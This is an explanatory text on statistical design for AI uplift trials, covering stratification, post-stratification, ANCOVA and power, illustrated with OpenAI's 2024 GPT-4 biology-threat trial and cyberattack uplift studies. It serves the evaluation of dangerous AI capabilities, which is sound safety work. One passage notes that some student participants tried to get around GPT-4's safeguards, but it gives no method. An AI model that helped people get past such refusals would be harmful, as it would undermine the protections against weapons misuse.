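# Stratification, covariate adjustment and within-participant designs in AI uplift trials

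## Why small uplift trials give imprecise answers

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people's performance on a task with and without access to AI. One group, the AI arm, uses a language model, and the other, the control arm, does not. Both groups can usually use the internet. The uplift is the difference between their results. Researchers have run such trials on programming and customer service, where uplift is a benefit, and on tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, where it is a danger. AI developers and governments increasingly consult the trials of dangerous skills when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

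AI uplift trials tend to be small, which makes their estimates imprecise. Statistical techniques can improve precision without more participants, but how well they work depends on the source of the imprecision.

### What an uplift trial estimates

A biology student given a laboratory planning task would get one score working with AI and another working without it. The difference between these two scores, which statisticians call potential outcomes, is the effect of AI on that student. Nobody can observe both scores, because the student meets the task for the first time only once. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that uplift trials borrow this framework from medicine and economics, and that it makes explicit the assumptions under which a trial can measure cause and effect.

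A trial can estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean of the individual effects Y(1) − Y(0) over all participants. Here Y(1) is a person's score with AI and Y(0) is the same person's score without it. The average can hide differences between participants, since it would be zero if AI helped half of them and hindered the other half equally. The usual estimate is the mean score in the AI arm minus the mean score in the control arm.

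That subtraction gives a fair answer only if the arms are alike apart from the AI. If participants picked their own arm, the most motivated or skilled might choose the AI, and their higher scores would look like uplift. Random assignment stops participants' traits from influencing which arm they join. Over many repetitions of the trial, the arms would match on average in expertise, motivation and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure.

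In any single trial, the two arms will not match exactly. Suppose that 20 of 40 participants have laboratory experience and that 20 people are randomly assigned to each arm. One arm will get 13 or more of the experienced people about 11% of the time. If experienced people outscore the others by ten points, a split of 13 to 7 creates a three-point gap between the arms even if AI has no effect. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* describes a similar case in a medical trial of a treatment for fluid around the lungs, where the two arms happened to start with different amounts of fluid. Correcting for this changed the estimated effect from −12.3 to −7.6.

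Accidents of this sort contribute to a trial's standard error, the typical distance between its estimate and the average estimate over many repetitions, but they do not make the trial invalid. *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (Senn, 2011) lists as myths the beliefs that valid inference requires balanced arms and that randomization lets researchers ignore the characteristics they have measured.

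Recruiting more participants makes an estimate more precise but does not reduce bias, which is the difference between the estimate's average over many repetitions of the trial and the true effect. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift trials than in drug trials, because a control participant can find a chatbot far more easily than an experimental drug. If one in ten control participants secretly used AI and gained as much from it as the AI arm did, the trial would on average report nine-tenths of the true effect, whether it had 50 participants or 5,000.

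### Why trials of dangerous skills are small

The people whose abilities matter most are would-be attackers, who do not sign up for experiments. Researchers instead study stand-ins such as students and professionals, but suitable ones can be scarce or expensive. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. The median trial in their interviews had 110 participants. In cybersecurity, Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice from a Stanford project, offers experts $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, fees for 150 experts would total $300,000, excluding the cost of building tasks and grading answers.

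Biology trials also need laboratories and safety supervision. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial with 153 novices. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. METR considers the supply of skilled staff a tighter constraint than money. It also expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define, and research with both peaceful and harmful uses needs closer oversight.

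A team also cannot keep recruiting until it has enough people, because few people will still be using the systems it tested if the results come years late. Developers launched four new frontier models while the 153-person trial was under way.

### How large an effect a small trial can detect

Let σ stand for the standard deviation of the outcome, roughly the typical distance of one participant's score from the average. Its square, σ², is the variance. The mean of n independent scores has variance σ²/n, so means of larger groups wobble less. When N people split equally between two arms, each arm has N/2 people and each arm's mean has variance 2σ²/N. The variances of two independent means add up when one is subtracted from the other, which gives

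variance of the estimated effect = 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N.

The standard error is the square root of this, 2σ/√N. The formula assumes that scores are equally spread out in both arms. When they are, an equal split is the most precise, as J-PAL's guide *Power calculations* points out. J-PAL is a research centre known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes.

Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if an estimate at least that far from zero, in either direction, would turn up less than 5% of the time when the true effect was zero. In practice the estimate must lie about 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives a power of only about 50%, because half of all repetitions would land below the bar. For 80% power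 the true effect has to sit another 0.84 standard errors higher. The sum, 2.8, is the multiplier that Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, teaches to economics students. The minimum detectable effect, meaning the smallest true effect that a trial would detect with 80% probability, is therefore

2.8 × 2σ/√N = 5.6σ/√N.

| Participants (N) | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28σ | 0.79σ |
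| 100 | 0.20σ | 0.56σ |
| 150 | 0.16σ | 0.46σ |

If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, these trials can reliably detect uplifts of about 1.6, 1.1 and 0.9 points. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 standard deviations as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, though J-PAL, which quotes it, warns that it may not suit every field. By this rule, a trial of 50 people can reliably detect only large effects. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so tripling the trial to 150 people lowers the minimum detectable effect only from about 1.6 points to 0.9. To detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, a trial needs about 500 people.

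Power falls quickly when the true effect is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. In a worked example from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, a trial of 80 people has about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. The standard error in a trial of that size is 0.22 standard deviations, so an estimate has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Any significant positive estimate therefore overstates the true effect of 0.25 by at least 75%.

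In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI and set everyone the same kinds of cybersecurity challenge. On the easiest chain of attacks, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and technical participants' rate was 5 points higher. Most of the trial's estimates of uplift in completing whole attacks were not statistically significant. For an outcome of success or failure, σ is 0.5 when half the participants succeed, so a trial of 157 people has a minimum detectable effect of about 22 percentage points. This minimum is lower when successes are rarer, and higher for any subgroup, such as the novices. A trial of this size could easily fail to detect an 18-point rise in successful attacks, which would matter a great deal to anyone defending a network.

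An insignificant result of this kind leaves open both a negligible effect and a worrying one. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from a biosecurity organisation, warns that readers may take such a result to mean "no risk" when the trial was incapable of revealing the risk. (The models in the hacking trial dated from 2025, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI available by April 2026 had made offensive skills much more widely accessible.)

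### Where the variation comes from

Under the formula 4σ²/N, the standard error shrinks if N rises or σ² falls. If N cannot be increased, researchers can still reduce the part of σ² that affects the comparison between working with AI and working without it. McKenzie gives economists similar advice in *Designing and Analyzing Powerful Experiments*: for a given sample size, choices about design, measurement and analysis can all raise power.

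Leaving the effect of AI aside, one person's score on one task has four ingredients:

score = overall average + person + task + noise.

The person term is how much better or worse this participant does than others across tasks in general, because of training, talent or familiarity with AI. The task term is how much easier or harder this task is than the rest. Noise is whatever is left when a particular person attempts a particular task: a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep, a stray search result, a grader's generous mood. If the ingredients are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

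σ² = σ²(person) + σ²(task) + σ²(noise).

In a parallel design, each participant works under only one condition, so differences between the people in the two arms affect the comparison. Differences between tasks affect it only if the tasks done with AI differ from those done without it.

Stratified randomization sorts participants into groups, such as experts and students, and randomizes separately within each. This removes the differences between those groups from the comparison. Covariate adjustment corrects the comparison for a characteristic of people or tasks that researchers measured before treatment, which removes whatever differences that characteristic predicts. A within-participant design compares each person's work with AI to the same person's work without it, which removes all lasting differences between people.

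How much variation a technique removes in a given trial depends on correlation, written ρ (rho), which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, the quantities have no straight-line relationship. At 1, they follow a rising straight line exactly, and at −1 they follow a falling one exactly.

Suppose every participant takes a test of relevant knowledge before randomization (a pre-test), and researchers use the scores to predict each person's result in the trial. The prediction errors will vary less than the results themselves. The proportional reduction in variance is called the share of variance explained, and for a straight-line prediction it equals ρ², the square of the correlation between pre-test score and result. Moderate correlations are therefore less useful than they sound. A pre-test that correlates 0.5 with the result explains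 a quarter of the variance, and explaining half takes a correlation of about 0.7.

For two scores from the same person, on tasks of equal difficulty, correlation has another meaning. Both scores contain the same lasting ability, and each has its own separate noise, so the correlation between them is the share of variance that lies between people:

ρ = σ²(person) / (σ²(person) + σ²(noise)).

Here the share is ρ, not ρ². J-PAL uses the same ratio for people who live in the same village or attend the same school. In an uplift trial, each participant corresponds to a village or school, and that participant's scores correspond to the people in it.

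This ratio also limits how much precision a team can gain by giving each participant more tasks. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in each person's score, but not the differences between people. If 50 people in a parallel design each complete the same ten tasks and ρ is 0.5, the trial has 500 scores, but its estimate is only as precise as one from 91 people who did a single task each. Adding more tasks could never make it more precise than an estimate from 100 people doing one task each.

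## Randomizing experts and students separately: OpenAI's 2024 biology trial

Some differences in how well participants will perform are easy to predict before a trial starts. A biologist with a PhD will usually plan laboratory work better than an undergraduate will. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that recruited both and randomized each group separately. The trial is a simple example of stratified randomization, although its results are a poor guide to current AI because it tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

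### What OpenAI did and found

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with biology PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, a random half had only internet access and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on the same five research tasks, which covered the stages of creating a biological threat from the initial idea to release. Biosecurity specialists graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

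Accuracy scores, which measured whether an answer included every key step, were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness scores, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details, were 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the length of AI-written text, since people who search the web do not write down everything they find. It found no clear effect on originality, the time people took or how difficult they found the tasks.

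None of the gains was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI ran many tests. It used a one-sided t-test for each group, task and measure to check whether the AI arm's mean was higher by more than chance would readily explain. Two groups, five tasks and five measures make 50 tests. If AI had no effect, 50 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce two or three significant results on average. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If it counted all 50, the threshold fell to 0.1%. With 25 people in each arm, that raises the minimum detectable effect of a single test from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.1.

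Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction. The critics have a good point, because whether GPT-4 makes answers more accurate is a single question, and a total over five tasks is proportionally less noisy than the score on any one of them. If OpenAI had named total accuracy in advance as its main outcome, with one test for it, that test would have needed no correction. Choosing it after seeing the results is less convincing, and OpenAI does not specify whether the footnote refers to experts, students or both. The trial is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped, and it is certainly not evidence that GPT-4 made no difference.

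OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. It had limited the number partly for safety, because every participant learns something about creating biological threats. The scoring probably added noise. An answer that missed a preliminary step earned no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, so, as Walsh points out, someone who made an early mistake could score about as low as someone who knew nothing.

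### How stratified randomization works

A team that wants to stratify a trial goes through five steps:

1. Choose a characteristic that it can record before randomization and that is likely to predict the outcome. OpenAI used expertise, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends AI literacy as well.
2. Sort the participants into strata according to that characteristic.
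3. Randomize within each stratum, so that the same share of each one joins the AI arm.
4. In each stratum, subtract the control arm's mean score from the AI arm's.
5. Average these differences, weighting each stratum by its share of the participants.

If the team knows all the participants in advance, it can shuffle the list for each stratum and give AI to the top half. Often people enrol over several weeks and the team cannot be sure how many will come, in which case it can use permuted blocks. A block of four contains two AI places and two control places in random order, which the next four experts to enrol take in turn. Whenever a block is full, the stratum has equal numbers in both arms.

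Anyone who has seen the first three assignments in a block of four can work out the last. Staff in an uplift trial can usually see who is using AI, so a recruiter who hoped for a large effect could hold back a promising participant until an AI place was due. *Randomization in substance abuse clinical trials* suggests varying block size at random, which makes the next assignment harder to guess.

The weighted average in the last step is

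estimated uplift = Σ (nₖ/N) × (uplift in stratum k),

where nₖ is the number of participants in stratum k, N is the total and Σ means a sum over all the strata. OpenAI's two strata were equal in size, so the average gain in accuracy is half of 0.88 plus half of 0.25, or about 0.57 points. If the same gains had come from 30 experts and 70 students, the average would have been 0.44. An overall estimate always depends on the mix of people in the trial.

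OpenAI's average is further complicated because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. Students used the standard version, while experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions. OpenAI would not release that version to people it had vetted less thoroughly. About 10% of the students' conversations with the model included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. The research-only version also tended to write longer lists and give more figures.

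Both estimates are still fair because participants were randomized within each stratum. The 0.88 estimates what the research-only version did for experts, and the 0.25 estimates what the standard version did for students. Their average, 0.57, estimates the typical gain when each group has the version that OpenAI gave it, and testing that average is a valid way to test whether access to GPT-4 helped overall. But it doesn't estimate the effect of either version on the whole group. It also leaves out the combination that might worry a government most, a novice using a model without safeguards. If refusals held the students back, the average understates what the research-only version would have done for all 100 people.

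### How much precision stratifying adds

Stratifying works by dividing the variance of the outcome into two parts:

σ² = σ²(between) + σ²(within).

The between part comes from the gaps between the strata's average scores, and the within part is the average variance inside a stratum. Each stratum is a small trial of its own. By the formula for a parallel design, the estimate from stratum k has variance 4σₖ²/nₖ, where σₖ² is the variance of scores inside that stratum. Multiplying an estimate by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so stratum k contributes

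(nₖ/N)² × 4σₖ²/nₖ = (4/N) × (nₖ/N) × σₖ²

to the variance of the overall estimate. Adding up the strata gives

variance with stratified randomization = 4σ²(within)/N.

Without stratification, the variance of the estimate is 4σ²/N. Stratifying removes the part due to differences between strata, so the variance falls by the share of outcome variance that lies between them.

Suppose a trial has 50 experts and 50 students, experts score two points higher on average, and scores have a standard deviation of two points within each stratum. Each stratum's mean is one point from the overall mean, so the variance between strata is 1² = 1. The variance within them is 2² = 4, which makes the total 5, and 20% of it lies between the strata. Stratifying lowers the variance of the estimate from 4 × 5/100 = 0.20 to 4 × 4/100 = 0.16, and the standard error from 0.45 points to 0.40. An unstratified trial would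 need 125 participants, or 25% more, to reach the same precision.

The benefit grows with the square of the gap between strata. With two equal strata and a standard deviation of two points inside each, it works out as follows:

| Gap between strata | Share of variance between strata | Equivalent increase in participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 6% |
| 2 points | 20% | 25% |
| 4 points | 50% | 100% |

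A gap of two points here is one standard deviation. *Handling misclassified stratification variables in the analysis of randomised trials* (Yelland, Louise and colleagues, 2023) treats a gap of that size as large but realistic for a medical trial. The gap in OpenAI's trial may have been smaller, because its students were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25. If they trailed the experts by only half a standard deviation, stratifying a trial of 100 helped about as much as adding six people.

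*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes the improvement as a reduction in "ex-post" bias, meaning bias once the assignments are known. Stratifying rules out uneven assignments, such as 13 experienced participants in one group and 7 in the other, which bias the estimate in this sense.

Sorting people into the wrong strata reduces the benefit of stratifying. If one in ten people in each stratum of the worked example really belonged in the other, the gap between the strata's means would shrink from 2 points to 1.6, and the share of variance between them would fall from 20% to about 13%. Error rates in medical trials have reached 17%, according to Yelland and colleagues. They recommend using corrected strata in the analysis if researchers are equally likely to discover errors in both arms. In an uplift trial, staff who spend more time with the AI arm might discover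 more errors there.

### Sorting people after the trial

A team that did not stratify its randomization can still use strata in the analysis, which is called post-stratification. It calculates the difference between the arms within each stratum and averages these differences, weighted by stratum size, just as it would after stratified randomization. This compares experts with experts and students with students, but it cannot control how many of each were assigned to each arm.

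Suppose that a single draw for all 100 people puts 29 experts in the AI arm and 21 in the control arm. Post-stratification stops the surplus of experts from distorting the estimate, but the variance of the estimate for experts is still about 3% higher than with an even split. Having 21 experts instead of 25 in the control arm adds more variance than having 29 instead of 25 in the AI arm removes.

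This penalty is usually small. Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012) proved in *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments* that the variances of the two methods differ by an amount proportional to 1/N² or less. The variances shrink only in proportion to 1/N, so the difference becomes negligible as N grows. In the worked example with 100 participants, post-stratification gives a variance about 1% higher than stratified randomization. With 20 participants, it is about 6% higher. In one of their examples, with 40 people in four equal strata, the variance is about 0.15 with no adjustment and 0.11 with post-stratification, and their formula gives 0.10 for stratified randomization.

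Miratrix and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of a heart-monitoring catheter in 1,013 critically ill patients. By chance, more of the low-risk patients had received the catheter. Sorting patients into four strata by predicted risk of death changed the estimated effect on length and quality of life from −0.13 to −0.27, and cut its variance by an estimated 12% or more.

Post-stratification can increase the variance when there are many strata and they have little to do with the outcome. In a simulation by the same researchers, dividing people by an irrelevant characteristic into strata of ten people made the variance about 15% higher than with no adjustment, regardless of the trial's size. Stratifying by an irrelevant characteristic before randomization increases the variance much less, as long as the strata are few.

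Stratifying beforehand also makes researchers choose their strata before they see any results. If they stratify afterwards, they could try several groupings and report the one that gives the most striking answer. W. S. Gosset, the statistician who published as "Student", complained in 1923 that correcting figures after an experiment "savors of cooking". Researchers can remove most of this temptation by specifying the strata in a public analysis plan before the trial.

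### Analyses that ignore the strata

A team can stratify its randomization and then lose much of the benefit by analysing the results as if it had not. The usual standard error for a difference between two means depends on the full spread of scores in each arm, including the gap between experts and students, even though stratification has prevented this gap from affecting the estimate. In the worked example, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.45 points when the true one is 0.40. The estimate would be just as precise, but the team would overstate its standard error by about 12% and miss some real effects.

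Kahan and Morris (2011), in *Stratified randomisation*, trace the problem to a correlation between the arms. If a trial accepts whoever volunteers, some repetitions will attract more experts than others. Stratification splits the experts evenly between the arms, so a repetition with many experts has a high average in both. The two averages tend to rise and fall together, and this shared movement cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The usual formula does not account for the cancellation because it treats the arms as independent. In simulations by Yelland and colleagues, the correlation between the arms' means was 0.10 when two strata were one standard deviation apart and 0.53 when they were three apart.

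In the trial of a treatment for fluid around the lungs, an analysis that ignored the three characteristics used in the randomization gave standard errors 14–15% too large, according to *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials*. False positives occurred about 2.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and power was 59%, compared with 80% for an analysis that accounted for the characteristics.

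Analysts can fix this by estimating the effect within each stratum, or by fitting an equation to the scores (a regression) with terms for AI access and for each stratum. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment* explains that if the same share of every stratum has AI, adding the stratum terms corrects the standard error of the estimated uplift without changing the estimate. OpenAI avoided this mistake by testing experts and students separately.

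### Why a small trial cannot have many strata

Using too many strata can leave the arms unequal in size. Suppose that a team with 100 participants stratifies by two levels of expertise, three levels of AI use, two test sites and whether people have worked in a laboratory. This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 strata, with an average of about four people each. With blocks of four, many strata would end the trial with an unfilled block, and each unfilled block can leave one arm with one or two more people than the other. *Selecting a randomization method for a multi-center clinical trial* warns that several such surpluses in the same direction can add up to a sizeable imbalance across the whole trial. Some strata might also have nobody in one of the arms, and would then provide no estimate of uplift.

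Published limits on the number of strata vary. *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, a review of trials that randomize whole groups such as clinics, cites simulations in which stratification stopped working as the number of strata approached half the number of units to be randomized. It also cites other researchers who recommend staying below a quarter, which would mean fewer than 25 strata for 100 people. The 24 strata above are just within that limit. In *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, a survey of British trial researchers, suggestions for how many strata were too many ranged from 1 to 100.

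Extra strata also bring diminishing returns, because the first few capture most of the differences that a characteristic can predict. Miratrix and colleagues simulated a trial of 200 people with a numerical characteristic that helped predict the outcome, and post-stratified them into one to 20 strata. Five strata gave the most precise estimate. With more, the variance levelled off and then rose. For most uplift trials of 50 to 150 people, two to five strata based on the strongest available predictor are a sensible choice. A characteristic such as a test score doesn't need to be divided into strata, because regression can use the score itself.

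### Separate answers for experts and students

Stratifying makes the overall estimate more precise, but it improves the separate estimates for experts and students much less. In the worked example, the overall estimate has a standard error of 0.40 points. The separate estimates each have a standard error of 2 × 2/√50 = 0.57 points, because each stratum has only 50 people. Stratification helps these estimates a little by guaranteeing that 25 people from each group use AI.

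Comparing the two uplifts is harder still. Whether AI helps experts more than students is a question about an interaction, meaning a difference between two effects. With two equal strata of N/2 people, each stratum's estimate has variance 4σ²(within)/(N/2) = 8σ²(within)/N. The variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

variance of the difference in uplift = 16σ²(within)/N.

This is four times the variance of the overall estimate, so the standard error is twice as large. A trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a one-point difference in uplift as it does to detect a one-point overall uplift.

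Simulations by Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, gave the same factor of four. In the simulations, the required sample grew at least a hundredfold when the interaction was less than a fifth of the overall effect. This follows from the formula, in which halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample. According to Brookes and colleagues' *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004), a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size.

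In OpenAI's trial, the gain in accuracy was 0.63 points larger for experts than for students. If scores had a standard deviation of two points inside each group, the standard error of this difference was 0.8 points. The data would then be compatible with experts gaining up to about 2.2 points more than students, or students gaining up to about 0.9 points more than experts. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.63 points would take about 1,260 people. The 13-point gap between novices' and technical participants' gains in the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues is similarly uncertain, with a standard error of about 16 points if half the participants had succeeded and the two groups had been equal in size.

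Researchers often test each group separately and wrongly conclude that AI helps one but not the other when only one result is significant. Suppose that AI helps experts and students equally, and that the whole trial has 80% power to detect the overall effect. Each group has half the participants and therefore only about 51% power, so about half the time exactly one group will show a significant effect. In simulations by Brookes and colleagues in 2001, separate tests wrongly indicated a difference between subgroups in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on the settings. A direct test of the interaction did so in 5% of cases, the expected rate at the 5% significance level.

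Even with a precise estimate of the difference, OpenAI could not have known whether expertise caused it. Only the experts had the research-only version of GPT-4, and about half of the students used language models every day outside the trial, while very few experts did. Randomization made the two arms comparable within each group, but it did not make experts comparable to students. OpenAI could have separated the effect of expertise from that of the model version by randomly assigning some experts to the standard version, without giving any student the research-only version. With only 50 experts, though, dividing them among three conditions would have made each comparison even less precise.

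## Adjusting for a score measured before the trial: evidence from 50 medical trials

Stratifying by expertise leaves much of the variation between participants unaccounted for, because two students in the same stratum can know very different amounts about laboratory work. A pre-test can capture more of this variation because it gives each participant a score instead of a category. Analysts can adjust for that score using analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), a regression with the pre-test score as the covariate.

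The broadest evidence on adjustment comes from medicine. In a reanalysis of 50 trials, adjusting for a score measured before the trial typically helped about as much as recruiting 15% more participants. In an uplift trial, adjusting for scores on a good knowledge test might help more than that, but it could also help less for several reasons.

### How the adjustment works

ANCOVA fits this equation to the participants' scores:

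result = a + τ × AI + b × pre-test + error,

where AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for people in the control arm. On a graph of results against pre-test scores, this gives two parallel lines, one for each arm. Their slope, b, is the number of extra points people tend to score in the trial for each extra point on the pre-test. The coefficient on AI access, τ (tau), is the vertical gap between the lines. It estimates how much better people do with AI than people with the same pre-test score do without it.

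Fitting the lines by least squares, which makes the squared errors as small as possible in total, gives

estimated uplift = (difference in mean results) − b × (difference in mean pre-test scores).

A made-up trial of eight people shows the arithmetic:

| | Pre-test scores | Mean | Results, in the same order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 7 | 5, 7, 9, 7 | 7 |
| Control arm | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 4, 4, 8, 4 | 5 |

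The AI arm scored two points higher on average in the trial, but it also started two points ahead on the pre-test. To find b, we take each person's distance from their own arm's mean on each test and multiply the two distances. These products add up to 10, and the squared pre-test distances add up to 20, so b = 10/20 = 0.5. A head start of two points therefore predicts a lead of about one point in the trial, and the adjusted uplift is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the control arm had started ahead, the adjustment would have raised the estimate.

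### How much precision a pre-test adds

Adjusting for a pre-test removes the share ρ² of the variance that it explains, where ρ is its correlation with the results among people in the same arm:

variance of the adjusted estimate ≈ 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N.

An adjusted trial of N people is thus about as precise as an unadjusted trial of N/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation (ρ) | Variance remaining | Equivalent increase in participants | Minimum detectable effect, 100 people |
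|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none | 0.56σ |
| 0.3 | 91% | 10% | 0.53σ |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 0.48σ |
| 0.7 | 51% | 96% | 0.40σ |

Raising a pre-test's correlation with the outcome from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the standard error by more than adding a pre-test with a correlation of 0.5 to a trial that had none. If the trial also stratifies by expertise, the benefits of stratification and the pre-test overlap, and the pre-test's further benefit depends only on its correlation with the outcome within strata. In the earlier example of 50 experts and 50 students, a pre-test with a correlation of 0.5 within each group would lower the standard error from 0.40 points to 0.35.

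The formula leaves out the variance added by having to estimate b. Siegfried, Senn and Hothorn (2021), in *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials*, give the size of this increase for trials with equal arms and normally distributed covariates. Adjusting for k covariates multiplies the variance by (N − 3)/(N − 3 − k) on average, before counting the variance that they explain. For a single pre-test this adds 2% in a trial of 50 people and 6% in a trial of 20, so adjusting for the pre-test lowers the variance on average if its correlation with the results is above about 0.15 with 50 people or 0.24 with 20. Ten covariates would add 27% with 50 people and 143% with 20.

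### Why subtracting the pre-test is usually worse

A simpler way to use a pre-test is to subtract it from the result and compare the arms' average gains (change scores). In the made-up trial the average gain is zero in both arms, so the estimated uplift is zero. This method treats a two-point head start as worth two points in the trial, when it appears to have been worth one.

If both tests have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of one person's gain is

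σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ².

Subtracting the pre-test therefore multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.3 the factor is 1.4, which makes a trial of 100 people only as precise as an unadjusted trial of 71. At 0.5, subtraction makes no difference to precision. At 0.7 the factor is 0.60, which is an improvement, but ANCOVA's is 0.51. Subtraction's factor exceeds ANCOVA's by (1 − ρ)², so in a reasonably large trial subtraction is never more precise than ANCOVA.

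Subtraction also makes little sense when the tests have different scales. An uplift trial might use a multiple-choice quiz as its pre-test and a graded laboratory plan as its outcome, and the difference between those two scores has no clear meaning. ANCOVA avoids this because b converts quiz points into plan points.

### Freedman's objection and Lin's reply

Ignoring the pre-test sets the slope at 0, and subtracting it sets the slope at 1. ANCOVA estimates the slope from the trial's own data, which the statistician David Freedman argued has problems that are easy to miss. The regression equation assumes that results rise in a straight line with pre-test scores and that AI adds the same number of points for everyone. Randomization makes the arms alike on average, but it doesn't make either assumption true.

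Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, worked from potential outcomes instead. He proved that adjustment can make an estimate less precise, even in a very large trial, that the usual standard error can be too large or too small, and that the adjusted estimate has a bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Freedman illustrated the bias with a trial of six people, in which one person gets treatment A, one gets B and four get C. Everyone would score two points higher with C than with A. Over all 30 possible assignments, the adjusted estimate of that difference averages 0.7 points. (Freedman's published figures differ because they average over only 15 of the assignments.) The example is extreme because it compares four people with one and uses a covariate whose relationship with the outcome is strongly nonlinear.

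Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, replied that in large enough samples these problems are minor or easy to fix. Freedman's own results show that adjustment cannot reduce precision in a large trial with two equal arms, and that the usual standard error is then either right or too large. In the made-up trial, for example, the slope is 0.6 in the AI arm and 0.4 in the control arm when each is fitted separately. A shared slope of 0.5 corrects the AI arm too little and the control arm too much, but the two errors cancel out, which they would not do if the arms were very unequal. In one of Lin's examples, nine-tenths of the participants are in one arm, and a shared slope moves the estimate by 92 points when the correct adjustment is 28.

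Lin's remedy is to give each arm its own slope by adding a covariate-by-treatment interaction to the equation:

result = a + τ × AI + b × (pre-test − average) + c × AI × (pre-test − average) + error.

The uplift is now the gap between the two lines at the average pre-test score. In the made-up trial, that average is 6 and the lines there are at 6.4 and 5.4, so the uplift is still 1. Lin proved that in large samples, adjusting with separate slopes is never less precise than not adjusting, even if straight lines fit the data badly. In a simulation of 1,000 people with strongly curved relationships and three-quarters of the people in one arm, the standard error was 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with a shared slope and 0.081 with separate slopes. With equal arms, it was 0.053 without adjustment and 0.047 with either type of adjustment.

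For the second problem, Lin recommended robust standard errors. These use each participant's own prediction error instead of assuming that errors are equally spread out for everyone.

As Lin explains in *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments*, a shared slope can reduce precision in a large two-arm trial only under one of two unusual conditions: more than three-quarters of the participants are in one arm, or the covariate is more closely related to the effect of treatment than to the outcome. In an uplift trial with equal arms, the first condition cannot hold, and the second may hold but does not reduce precision.

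### What remains of the objection with 20 to 50 people

Lin's guarantees are for large samples. In a trial of 20 to 50 people, adjustment can bias the estimate, but the bias is unlikely to matter much. With equal arms and one covariate, it depends mainly on whether AI helps people at both extremes of the pre-test more, or less, than people in the middle. Suppose the extra benefit grows with the square of the distance from the average pre-test score, and is half a standard deviation for people one standard deviation above or below the average. By Lin's formula, the bias in a trial of 20 would be about 0.05σ, a ninth of the unadjusted estimate's standard error of 0.45σ.

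Standard errors are a bigger worry, because even the robust kind tends to be too small in small samples. Lin checked them using data from 157 male students in a trial of cash rewards for good grades, a size typical of the larger uplift trials. Lin randomly reassigned the students 250,000 times, assuming no true effect, and the 95% confidence intervals contained zero 94.4% to 95.1% of the time. *Covariate adjustment and estimation of difference in proportions in randomized clinical trials* (2023) simulated smaller trials, of 30, 60 and 90 people, with yes-or-no outcomes. The usual standard errors gave too many false positives, especially in the smallest trials. Two corrected versions of the robust standard error, HC2 and HC3, reduced the problem by enlarging the prediction errors used in the calculation, most of all for people with unusual covariates.

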